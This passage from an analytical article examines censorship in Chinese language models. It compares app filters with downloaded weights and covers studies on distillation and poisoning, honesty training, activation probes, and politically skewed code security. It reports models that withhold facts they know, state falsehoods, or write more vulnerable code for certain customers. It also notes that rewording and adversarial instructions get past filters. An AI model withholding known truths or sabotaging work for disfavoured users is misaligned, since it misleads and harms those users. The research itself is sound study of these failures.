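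Tests inside and outside the app have to use the same language and script. Ozerov found slightly more favourable answers in the simplified characters of mainland China than in the traditional ones of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Search should be off in both tests, and each question needs a new conversation. One early user of a local model noticed that it became more explicit about the deaths in 1989 the longer they had chatted before asking.

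Finally, the tester has to repeat the questions. Suppose a model evades a certain question half the time wherever it runs. A tester who asks the app once and the weights once has a one in four chance of seeing the app evade and the weights answer, which looks exactly like a filter. Totals are steadier, but not as steady as they seem. If the 100 questions in the example are a random sample and the tester asks each one once, the standard error of the gap is

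$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{100}} \approx 0.068,$$

or about 7 points. A true gap anywhere from about 12 to 38 points could easily have produced the observed 25.

None of the published tests of Chinese chatbots described below meets all of these conditions. Several come close enough to be evidence against the popular claims that local copies of Chinese models are uncensored and that the app adds no censorship beyond what is already in the model.

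### Are local copies uncensored?

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and people began arguing about whether copies run outside the company's app were censored too. Sherwood News' *A free, powerful Chinese AI model just dropped* reported censorship in the hosted version and, to a lesser extent, in local copies. Some people who had installed a version at home disagreed, saying theirs would talk openly about Tiananmen, Taiwan and Winnie the Pooh, a mocking nickname for Xi Jinping.

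People who found censorship and people who found none could both be right, because several very different downloads had "DeepSeek-R1" in their names. The full model has 671 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary home computer. DeepSeek also released six much smaller models, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. At least some of the people who found no censorship had been running these smaller models.

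*R1dacted* tested both kinds. The test required questions that R1 censored and other models did not. An existing set of 1,156 prompts on Communist Party topics was of little use because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent of them. Many of those prompts asked for something harmful and would have drawn a refusal whatever country they mentioned.

The team built its own set of questions, starting from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that China Digital Times, an independent news organisation, had archived. It drew 96 sensitive topics from these articles. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about the topics, and the team searched two collections of about 85 million posts each, from Twitter and Reddit, for clearly worded questions about them. The team discarded questions that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, put the rest to R1, and kept those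 that R1 censored. This left 10,030 questions in English, about 90 percent of them from social media.

The 10,030 questions therefore include only those R1 censored, so the total doesn't show how often R1 censors. Other figures in the study come closer to a rate. Of the 1,164 questions GPT-4o wrote, roughly 1,030 stayed in the final set, so R1 must have censored at least 88 percent of them. The team also had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics and kept them all, whether or not R1 censored them. R1 censored every question on 66 topics and more than 90 percent of the questions on 86. The lowest rate, 67 percent, was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrialisation campaign. These questions were probably more pointed than most, because the team had told GPT-4.1 to write as an interviewer researching sensitive political topics.

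Only 2.7 percent of R1's censored answers were refusals. In the other 97.3 percent, the reasoning was blank and the answer was a standard passage favourable to China. When the team asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, the answer called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and gave no history of the movement. The team used the released weights rather than DeepSeek's app, so the app's filters can't explain these answers.

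The team then translated the questions. R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. Comparing these rates with English is unfair because the team had selected questions that R1 censored in English, and questions chosen that way will tend to be censored less often in any second test. The order of the other three languages is better evidence, and it suggests that the training carried over to Farsi much less than to Chinese. The app and the download also have to be tested in the same language, because an app tested in Chinese and a download tested in Farsi would differ by about 38 points even if the app had no filter.

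The six distilled models showed almost none of this behaviour. On the same 10,030 English questions, each censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of its answers, or about 15 to 30. Most of these cases concerned Tiananmen, and in most the model wrote some reasoning, sometimes incoherent, before refusing. People who installed a small "DeepSeek-R1" at home and found it frank were therefore describing their copy accurately, but it was a different model from the one in the app.

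Distillation does not always remove censorship this well. The team trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten of these answers, about 1 percent of the training set, the model gave censored answers to 82 percent of 200 other questions about Taiwan. With 30, it did so for 95.5 percent. When the ten answers were identical refusals instead of set passages, the figure was 98.5 percent, perhaps because a fixed sentence is easier to memorise.

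The added examples did little harm to the model's scores in mathematics and science, but they affected its answers to other questions about China, and the model began to skip its reasoning on some science questions. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to make its six small models. Since such a small share was enough in this experiment, those samples probably contained very few censored answers, though nobody outside the company can check this.

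Tests of more recent Qwen models give less support to the claim that local copies are uncensored. SpeechMap, a public research project, tested the Qwen3 generation in May 2025. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that SpeechMap found the open-weight versions broadly censored criticism of China, most thoroughly in Chinese, also in English, and only occasionally in Finnish. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI put 113 sensitive political questions in Chinese to Qwen3.8-27B, and another language model judged 98 of the answers (87 percent) censored.

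Interpretic doesn't name the judging model or say whether anyone checked its verdicts. The company also publishes a modified version of Qwen, so it has an interest in reporting a high number of censored answers from the original. But the same judge marked only four of the modified version's answers as censored, so it doesn't mark everything that way.

That month, CBS News reported research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. The research was probably Hirundo's, since the subject matches and Luria writes that the company had published its 89.8 percent result for Qwen earlier in October. Hirundo wrote the benchmark itself and also sells a fix for the behavior it measures.

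All these numbers depend heavily on what the testers asked and counted. Current Chinese models also differ from one another. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and described the evidence as extensive. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. A user who asks one local model a single frank question could therefore get a misleading impression of how Chinese models behave.

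### Does the app add anything?

*Controlling information in the age of AI*, from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), makes the opposite claim, that everything is already in the model. It describes propaganda and censorship as "baked into" Chinese chatbots. But RSF tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen as hosted services, and testing only the hosted service can't distinguish what is in the model from what the company adds to it.

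*R1dacted* comes closest to a direct comparison in a short passage about QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Run locally from downloaded weights, the model clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, and most of those refusals were about Tiananmen. On Alibaba's official website, the same model withheld many answers that the local copy gave.

This is good evidence that the service added something, and probably a lot. It doesn't measure how much, because the team gives no count for the website and doesn't describe its search settings or system prompt. The figure of 13 also includes only clear refusals. QwQ may have slanted or trimmed other answers, in which case the figure understates what the weights contributed.

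The test that recorded 13 refusals from QwQ was in English and counted refusals, while the test behind the 87 percent figure for Qwen3.8 was in Chinese and counted censored answers more broadly. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't establish that Alibaba moved its rules from the filter into the weights, though such a move would fit the national standard, which took effect between the tests. Running both models on the same questions would be an easy way to check.

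An API is an intermediate case between the app and the downloaded weights, because the model runs on the company's servers but without the app. SpeechMap recorded many errors from the API of Qwen-Max, Alibaba's commercial model, and took them as a sign of an additional layer of censorship. That is plausible, but errors can also have ordinary causes such as overload, so the evidence would be stronger if they appeared mainly on questions about China. Qwen-Max is also a different model from the open-weight ones, so SpeechMap's result does not show how the same weights behave in two settings.

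In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's API to look for information that appeared in R1's reasoning but was censored in its final answer. They took 646 topics from the archive of deleted articles also used in *R1dacted*. In February and March 2025, they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each one as a social issue in China. For comparison, they added 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui.

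Twelve of the sensitive topics, or 1.9 percent, produced no answer. For four of them, the API returned the error "Content Exists Risk", a clear sign of a filter. The other eight got an empty reply, which is harder to interpret.

For the remaining topics, Qiu and colleagues counted how many of the topic's own words appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\text{topic words in the answer}}{\text{topic words in the reasoning}} \times 100.$$

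The score was zero on 72 topics, about 11 percent. In each case, R1 had reasoned about the topic and then given an answer that didn't contain a single word of it. This happened more often with specific events than with general themes, and most often with the legal system, politics and history. It never happened with the environment, technology or the 20 comparison topics.

These off-topic answers more likely come from the model's weights than from a stock reply substituted by the server. Running the same prompts on a downloaded copy would help settle the question.

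The 11 percent can't be compared directly with the higher rates in *R1dacted* because the two studies counted different things. *R1dacted* counts a slogan about Taiwan as censored, but the other study's relevance test passes it because it contains the word "Taiwan". The other study's prompts were also gentler, inviting comment on social issues rather than asking pointed questions.

In *R1dacted*, R1 left its reasoning blank whenever it censored an answer, in Chinese as well as English, but through the API it wrote at least some reasoning about every topic that wasn't blocked or left empty. The gentler prompts may explain this difference, or DeepSeek may have set the model up differently on its servers than in the download. If it did, the API changed the model's behaviour without a filter.

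Qiu and colleagues also tried to identify what was missing from R1's answers. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, had V3 write the answer likely to follow from it, and compared that text with R1's actual answer word by word. R1's answers contained fewer references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation, and sometimes more of the state's own language. This evidence is only suggestive. V3 is another DeepSeek model with trained-in rules of its own, so the comparison would miss words that both models avoid. Some of the differences may also reflect the two models' habits of phrasing.

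The API's filter seems to have been much lighter than the app's. In the recorded traffic described earlier, DeepSeek's website blocked more than a third of the test queries at least once, compared with at most 1.9 percent for the API. The questions were different, which may explain part of the gap. Still, it would make sense for a company to filter most heavily in the product that the Chinese public uses.

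### Inside other companies' products

Most people who use downloaded weights do so through a product that another company has built on them. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, and developers have made over 300,000 derivatives of them, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026).

Retraining a model for a new market doesn't necessarily remove the rules it learned in its original training. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found official Chinese positions in some Chinese open models that Japanese companies had retrained. A company that retrains a model to write better Japanese has no particular reason to change the model's answers about Taiwan.

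The new setting can also weaken the slant. Ozerov ran Chinese models inside two coding-agent harnesses, software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. The models typically refused less, endorsed official positions less and leaned less towards China overall. So even with the same weights, how much of the slant remains depends partly on the software the new operator builds around the model.

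A rule trained into a model's weights may become a filter in another company's product. Some companies use small "decision models" to determine what their AI systems may answer, search for or do, and many of the most popular are built on Qwen. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, describes a test that Hirundo ran with 496 matched pairs of requests, one about China and one about somewhere else. On a 100-point scale, a model from the American search company Perplexity rated the request about China an average of 16 points more deserving of restriction. Cloudflare's model showed nearly the same gap, and a comparable OpenAI model showed almost none.

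Hirundo attributes the gap to Qwen rather than to the American companies' own training data. When it changed only the Qwen part of the models, the gap shrank by 46 to 82 percent. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a correction can offset a bias that came from somewhere else. Google's own decision model also showed a gap of about 5 points, so some of the effect may not come from Chinese weights. If Hirundo is right about the rest, an American company's filter could block an American user's question about China because of how Alibaba trained Qwen.

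## Does training change what a model knows, or only what it says?

A model that denies the Tiananmen killings may never have learned about them. It may have the information but withhold it. Or training may have made the model favour the government's view in general, even in tasks unrelated to 1989.

All three would produce the same false answer, so a tester needs other evidence. If the weights contain a fact, the model should state it on some tries, or after training on unrelated subjects. If they don't, neither that training nor a different prompt should bring it out. Here, "knowing" a fact means only that the weights contain it in this sense. Evidence that a model knows a fact doesn't rule out a preference for the official view, which would show up in choices such as how well it works for different customers.

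### Facts that come back

Casademunt and colleagues tested the knowledge of two open-weight Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion weights and one with 8 billion. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Tibet and Xi Jinping. The larger Qwen model answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The team kept the 100 lowest-scoring questions, using 10 to tune its methods and 90 for the test.

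The team also needed a list of true facts to mark the answers against. GPT-4.1-mini, which discusses these subjects freely, answered each question 20 times. The team split the model's answers into single claims and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by a Google model. This produced more than 1,500 facts, for example that Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008 because of his work on Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms. The facts therefore come from one American model's account of Chinese history and were checked by another American model, not by historians.

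Each model then answered the 90 questions ten times.

| Model | Facts stated in an average answer | Answers that contradict at least one fact | Refusals | Facts stated correctly more often than contradicted, over ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 45% | 37% | 6% | 69% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 14% | 45% | 18% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 82% | 4% | 0% | 98% |

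The Qwen models often stated falsehoods, but in fewer than half of their answers. Over ten tries, the larger model got more than two thirds of the facts mostly right, which it could hardly have done by guessing.

The choice of questions affects all these rates. In the first round of scoring, a false answer got 0, a refusal 50 and a true answer 100, so questions the model usually answered falsely were more likely to be among the 100 lowest-scoring than questions it always refused. Casademunt and colleagues wanted this because they expected that simply suppressing refusals would largely solve a test full of refused questions. The rates therefore describe 90 questions chosen for bad answers, not how Qwen usually answers questions about China. Questions chosen after five bad answers will also tend to get somewhat better answers the next time, whatever the model knows.

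The strongest evidence of hidden knowledge comes from training models to be honest in general. In each training example, a user asked an assistant whether its last reply had been honest, and the assistant answered truthfully, admitting any deception. None of the examples dealt with the censored subjects. After this training, the larger model's score on a 100-point scale for accuracy and completeness rose from 43 to 52, and the smaller one's rose from 17 to 40. Over ten answers, the smaller model got 73 percent of the facts mostly right, up from 26 percent. Such examples can't teach a model when the founder of Falun Gong left China, so the facts must already have been in the weights.

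Ignorance therefore doesn't explain most of these false answers well. It may better explain false answers about obscure events, since GPT-5.2 was instructed to ask about the best-known aspects of each subject, and censored training data could leave real gaps elsewhere. Even after the honesty training, the smaller model never mentioned 7 percent of the facts, and it may not know those.

The reason the training worked is less clear. Training on ordinary chat examples, which weren't designed to teach honesty, also made the models' answers more truthful. When the team had a DeepSeek model rewrite the answers in those examples, the benefit disappeared. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that further training may undo some of the censorship training, or that the original examples may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values. In either case, the training led the models to state facts they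 already knew, but only the second explanation also involves a change in their outlook.

Changing the text around a question also helped, and the best methods worked on much larger models, raising DeepSeek-R1's score from 15 to about 80. The most effective prompts seem to have worked mainly by making the exchange look unlike an ordinary first question to a chatbot. A plain instruction to be honest helped less. This is consistent with training having taught the models a habit for one familiar setting. No method removed all the falsehoods. Even with the best one, the larger Qwen model contradicted at least one fact in 17 percent of its answers.

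### Can a model recognise its own false answers?

If a model withholds a fact that it knows, it should be able to spot the resulting falsehood. Casademunt and colleagues showed the Qwen models their own answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether they were accurate. The larger model flagged 81 percent of the untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of answer, was therefore

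$$\frac{0.81 + 0.92}{2} \approx 0.86.$$

Guessing would give 0.5, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.92 on the same answers. The smaller model scored 0.83, against 0.96 for GPT-4.1-mini.

This supports the view that models withhold what they know rather than lack the knowledge, but the test was easier than it sounds because it left out answers that were neither clearly truthful nor clearly untruthful. A model might also treat official statements as untruthful because it recognises their stock phrases, without comparing the statements with any fact.

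Asking a model about its own answers was less reliable. When asked whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased, the smaller model answered yes for 52 percent of its truthful answers and only 21 percent of its untruthful ones, so its replies were worse than chance at identifying untruthful answers.

The team also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The training examples were unrelated to China and came from models instructed to be either honest or deceptive. On the Qwen models' censored answers, these classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for the larger model and 0.83 for the smaller. Casademunt and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models represent internally whether their censored statements are true. But on a general test of true and false answers, the same classifiers scored only 0.61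 and 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. They may have detected something other than truth, such as an evasive tone.

### What happens inside when a model refuses?

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied eight open-weight models from American and Chinese developers and found a pattern in the activations that tracked how likely a model was to refuse a request. Strengthening the pattern produced more refusals and weakening it produced fewer. This part of the work used refusals of harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, so the pattern isn't specific to politics.

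They found a more political pattern in three of the small Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. On 1,455 prompts that researchers expected the Chinese Communist Party to find objectionable, these models skipped their usual written reasoning 60 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 5 percent on harmful prompts. Nearly all the political refusals came without reasoning. In another 33 to 44 percent of cases, depending on the model, the models skipped the reasoning but answered, often following the government's line.

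Political prompts therefore set off a different response from dangerous ones, at least in these models. The rates are hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*, which found almost no censorship in the same family of distilled models. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. *R1dacted* used questions that the full R1 had censored. Cyberey and Evans tested three models built on Qwen, and one of their two question collections contained questions that earlier Qwen models had refused.

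Cyberey and Evans also turned down the signal that went with skipped reasoning. A model that had refused to answer a question about why Tiananmen is a taboo subject then listed political suppression and government censorship among the reasons, so it still had the knowledge when it refused.

The Taiwan example is harder to interpret. Without any adjustment, the model skipped its reasoning and kept to the official position that there is one China. After a moderate adjustment it acknowledged that the issue was complex, and after a stronger one it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. A tester can check a recovered fact about 1989 against the historical record, but has no comparable way to tell which setting reveals what the model "really" thinks about Taiwan. The adjustment may have created a new opinion rather than revealed an existing one.

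The full DeepSeek-R1 can also refuse a request after deciding in its reasoning to help. The American security company CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, without DeepSeek's filters, and asked for ordinary code for various customers. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 refused 45 percent of the time when the customer was Falun Gong. In its reasoning, R1 sometimes noted that the group was sensitive, decided to focus on the technical work and wrote a detailed plan, often with pieces of code. It then answered with a one-line refusal. R1 was clearly able to do the task, and the refusal didn't follow from its written reasoning.

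### Testing for a preference

None of this settles whether a model favours the official view. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offer a more direct test. They ask a model to pick one outcome from each of many pairs, then check whether giving each outcome a single score can explain its choices.

Suppose a model compares three options for a museum exhibition, two at a time: the official account of 1989, eyewitness accounts, or no mention of it. If it prefers the official account to no mention, no mention to eyewitness accounts, and eyewitness accounts to the official account, its choices are circular, and no set of scores can fit them. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would make circular choices a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. If circular choices were rare across many sets of options, and the choices stayed the same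 when the questions were reworded, the model would have something like a stable preference.

None of the tests of Chinese models described here does this for positions that China's rules require. They do show whether the effects extend beyond the forbidden subjects, which is weaker but still useful evidence about preference.

### Questions about other countries

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, tested whether rules about China's own politics also affect how a model describes other countries, such as Estonia. In April 2026, the study asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan, in both English and Mandarin. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections and the treatment of minorities.

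Some answers hardly dealt with the country in the question. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia, then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and its hopes for "a shared future for mankind". Kimi replaced much or all of its answer with this kind of material on about one in three politically sensitive questions, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so on about one in four. Questions about food, geography and education got normal answers, except when they concerned Taiwan.

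The table shows how often each model did this on the ten most affected subjects.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

The subject of a question affected the scores, but a country's relations with China did not. On its face, this looks more like a habit that certain words trigger than a preference for China's friends, though the study could not have detected a model that treated Cuba more kindly than the United States. The scoring measured only how much Chinese content entered the answer, so an answer that harshly criticised the United States without using Beijing's language would have scored zero.

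The effect seems fairly narrow for Qwen, while for Kimi it covers much of politics. Qwen seldom brought China into answers about other countries' internal politics, yet it failed 86 percent of the time when asked about a country's policy on Taiwan.

These results may not come from the weights alone. CEIAS used OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to models on various companies' servers, and those companies may add their own system prompts or run modified versions. CEIAS asked each question once per language and used an AI model to score the answers. It plausibly attributes the spillover to China's regulations, but acknowledges that the models might behave differently when run locally.

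### Does the customer's name affect the code?

Computer code is a better test for a broad effect, because the quality of a login page shouldn't depend on its owner's politics. Three companies have tested whether it does, but all have a commercial interest in software security, and their results need more independent checking.

CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks under 121 descriptions of the customer, five times each, or 30,250 prompts in total. Without any description, 19 percent of the code was vulnerable to attack, compared with 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. A language model judged the code and agreed with a human reviewer about vulnerability in 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers.

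The Tibet result is less certain than it looks. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers (50 × 5) for each description. If the comparison figure also comes from 250 answers, the standard error of the gap is just under 4 points, so the 8-point gap is a little more than two standard errors. Among 120 descriptions, one or two would probably show an increase that large by chance. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs. Chance is therefore a less likely explanation, because it would not produce increases more often for politically sensitive names than for others.

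In *What's in America's Code?*, the contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American one. It reports that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had a vulnerability score 130 percent higher when the customer was a US federal agency. Scores for two other Chinese models rose by 5 and 20 percent, Kimi's stayed flat and the American model's did not rise. But because of refusals, only 1,016 of 3,389 runs produced code to score. The requests a model accepted may have differed in difficulty from one customer to the next, which could create or hide a gap in scores.

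Hirundo used a stricter measure in October 2026. It asked Qwen3-Coder to build a web service that stores users' secrets, changing only the customer, then attacked each working app with ready-made exploits. Attackers could break into 70 percent of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one, according to SecurityLab's *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (2026), a Russian news report. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) gives the headline figure for this result as 19 percent, because 70 is about 19 percent more than 59.

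With 190 apps for each contractor, the observed 11-point gap is consistent with a true gap of about 1 to 21 points. Almost 47 percent of the apps the model wrote for a Hong Kong democracy group also let any logged-in user read other people's secrets, compared with about 37 percent of those for neutral customers. Telling the model to write secure code didn't help. With that instruction, 74 percent of the US contractor's apps were still open to attack, compared with 59 percent of those for neutral customers.

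CrowdStrike had already run R1's raw weights, so Hirundo was not the first to show that the weakness is in the weights, although Luria writes that it was. Hirundo's more original evidence comes from altering the weights to remove the model's political slant, reportedly without using any programming tasks. The gap between the contractors then shrank to 56 against 55 percent. If removing the slant also removes the gap, the two are probably connected.

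The contractor figures alone only weakly support that connection. The gap fell by 10 points, but the standard error of that change is about 7, so the drop could be due to chance. The Hong Kong result is stronger because the group's apps went from leaking about 10 points more often than the neutral customers' apps to leaking 4 points less often, a change of more than two standard errors. However, SecurityLab reports that an independent check cast doubt on Hirundo's original finding.

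None of these tests shows intent. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on official positions may have taught the model negative associations with names such as "Uyghurs", which then made its code worse. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. If that happened here, a rule about speech would have unintentionally changed how well the model works for certain people.

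Two findings together are hard to reconcile with that explanation. CrowdStrike found that the code bias was often even stronger in a Llama model distilled from R1, but Casademunt and colleagues found that this distilled model stated falsehoods about censored subjects much less often than R1 did. If political training caused the weaker code, we would expect the two effects to rise and fall together. Perhaps distillation preserved the associations but not the false answers, or perhaps the bias has another source, such as the kind of code that usually appears near those names in training data. Comparing a model's code just before and just after its political training would help to identify the cause, but probably only the developer has both versions.

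## Which layer holds when wording, language or setting changes?

A content rule that works on a plain question may fail when a user rephrases the question, translates it or asks it inside another product. DeepSeek has published the most direct comparison of two layers under such changes, in which it tested its models with its own filter on and off. These general safety tests, mentioned earlier, leave out politics, so they don't show how well either layer censors political speech.

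### DeepSeek's filter on and off

The company's staff wrote 560 questions in Chinese and translated them into English, for 1,120 in total. GPT-4o then sorted the answers into unsafe, refused and safe, where a safe answer dealt with the question and gave suitable warnings. For the adversarial test, the staff randomly attached manipulative instructions from a collection of 2,232 to the same questions. The table gives the results from *DeepSeek-R1*, with the share of safe answers calculated by subtracting the unsafe and refused shares from 100%.

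| Model and wording | Filter | Unsafe | Refused | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, direct | Off | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| R1, direct | On | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| R1, adversarial | Off | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| R1, adversarial | On | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| V3, direct | Off | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| V3, direct | On | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
| V3, adversarial | Off | 36.4% | 8.9% | 54.7% |
| V3, adversarial | On | 2.3% | 46.5% | 51.2% |

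On direct questions, the filter turned about 22 of every 100 R1 answers into refusals. Roughly 17 of those answers would have been unsafe and 5 safe, so almost a quarter of the extra refusals blocked safe answers.

Under adversarial wording, R1's own training prevented few unsafe answers, while the filter let through even fewer than it did with the original questions. This is probably one reason: manipulative instructions are easy to recognise, and the review prompt tells V3, the reviewing model, to look for them. The test also favoured the filter because staff added instructions to the questions without rewriting them, so any listed keyword still triggered the review. An attacker who replaced the keywords could avoid the review, and DeepSeek reports no test of that.

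R1 and V3 also differ a lot without the filter. They share the same pretraining, but adversarial wording produced unsafe answers from R1 more than twice as often as from V3. How robust a trained-in rule is therefore depends heavily on post-training, and R1's result does not hold for every model.

DeepSeek also translated the questions into 50 languages, using only a sample for the rarer ones. It gave a safe answer full marks and a refusal four fifths, so a model's score is

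$$\text{score} = \text{safe} + 0.8 \times \text{refused}.$$

Across 50 languages, R1 scored 74.2 percent without the filter and 85.9 percent with it. Applying the same formula to the direct questions in the table gives 73.7 and 86.0 percent, so on average neither layer did noticeably worse when the test went beyond Chinese and English. This is surprising for the filter, which begins with a keyword list. The list may have entries in many languages, but DeepSeek doesn't explain the result. The average could hide low scores in some languages, although R1 without the filter scored at least 60 percent in all of them.

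Political rules seem to hold less well at both layers. Both usually stopped a plain question but did not reliably stop a determined user. Ablove and colleagues got past every filter they tested with simple rewording, and Casademunt and colleagues got much more accurate answers from R1 by changing the text around a question.

Rewording can work even against a filter that judges meaning. In November 2025, Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* tested DeepSeek with hundreds of questions, written in Traditional Chinese, about labour rights. The service tended to answer when the wording treated a problem as technical, and to delete the answer when it presented the same problem as a threat to people in power. It discussed strikes but blocked descriptions of lasting organisations such as independent unions. This pattern fits a filter that uses a language model better than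 one that uses a word list. However, Gazzetta gives no counts, and DeepSeek's output filter often blocks an answer on one try and not the next, so some of the contrasts could be due to chance.

An editor who knows the acceptable phrasing can get an answer that a factory worker asking directly will not get. A filter with this weakness may still achieve most of what a censor wants, because most people ask directly.

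### Language, customer and answer format

In October 2026, Ozerov, at the testing company Vals AI, found that ordinary changes of setting also change Chinese models' answers. He scored answers to hundreds of political questions from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable), with mixed answers at zero. An answer counted as favourable if it agreed with official positions, described the government positively by the standards of Western liberal democracy, or sided with state authority on a question of values.

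Most models, both Chinese and American, gave more favourable answers to questions in Simplified Chinese than to questions in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models.

Ozerov suspected that a model uses the language to infer who is asking and what answer would suit them. He tested this with the system prompts mentioned earlier, which named a company's country. Naming the United States generally made the answers less favourable to China, which supports his suspicion, though some models reacted more than others.

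Requiring a structured yes or no also changed Ozerov's results, sometimes substantially, and the models' written reasoning then discussed what answer the tester expected much more often. The gap between Simplified and Traditional Chinese was also much larger in a multiple-choice test than in free answers. A survey of yes-or-no questions may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model writes in conversation.

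As described earlier, models typically refused less and showed less slant when used as agents. But in some routine tasks that weren't about politics, models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. One of them was OpenAI's latest image model, so a model can do this without being trained under Chinese rules.

Most recent Chinese models in the study endorsed official positions more often than they refused. Blocking filters can't produce endorsements, and Ozerov's system prompts contained no instruction to do so, so the slant probably comes mostly from the weights. If so, a trained-in rule carries over into new languages and products, but its strength changes.

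### Why do the studies disagree about language?

RSF put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, and reports that questions in English, French and Japanese produced nearly the same refusals and official positions as questions in Mandarin. Rephrasing questions about human rights or the political system also made little difference. When RSF asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, the two replies were nearly identical and neither named her.

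Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, reports the opposite of Ozerov's pattern for several Chinese models. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in Traditional Chinese and English. An answer passed only if it avoided Beijing's terminology, did not evade the question, and acknowledged that Taiwan governs itself.

| Chinese model | Passes in Chinese (of 10) | Passes in English (of 10) |
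|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |

Ko suggests that Chinese developers may have tuned their models to spread official narratives among English speakers, but acknowledges that this is speculative. The numbers are too small to support it. Two models' results differ between languages by one net question in the direction Ko describes, one model's differ by one in the other direction, and two models failed every question in both languages.

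Only DeepSeek Chat's gap passed Ko's test of statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.046. That test uses an approximation that is unreliable for so few questions. DeepSeek Chat's results differed between languages on four questions, always in favour of Chinese. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all four would point in the same direction with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125,$$

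or one time in eight. The gap could easily be chance, especially since Ko checked several models for one.

Differences in method explain most of the conflict between RSF and Ozerov. If a chatbot's answer scored 0.4 on Ozerov's scale in English and 0.8 in Chinese, Ozerov would record a large shift, while RSF would count both answers as following the official line. RSF also chose subjects on which Chinese chatbots almost always refuse or repeat official positions, which leaves little room for a difference between languages. And it tested hosted services, where a filter can block an answer in any language.

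*Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) is consistent with this reading. In the audit, five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60 percent of the time when asked about false claims promoted by Beijing, and they repeated such claims in both English and Mandarin. On core subjects, then, translating a question seldom removes the rule, though it can change how strongly the answer favours the government.

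### Why can't a filter judge meaning perfectly?

Better engineering could fix some of these weaknesses, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can enforce a rule about meaning in every case. A rule about meaning, such as a ban on harming the nation's image, is harder to check than a rule about form, such as a ban on a listed word.

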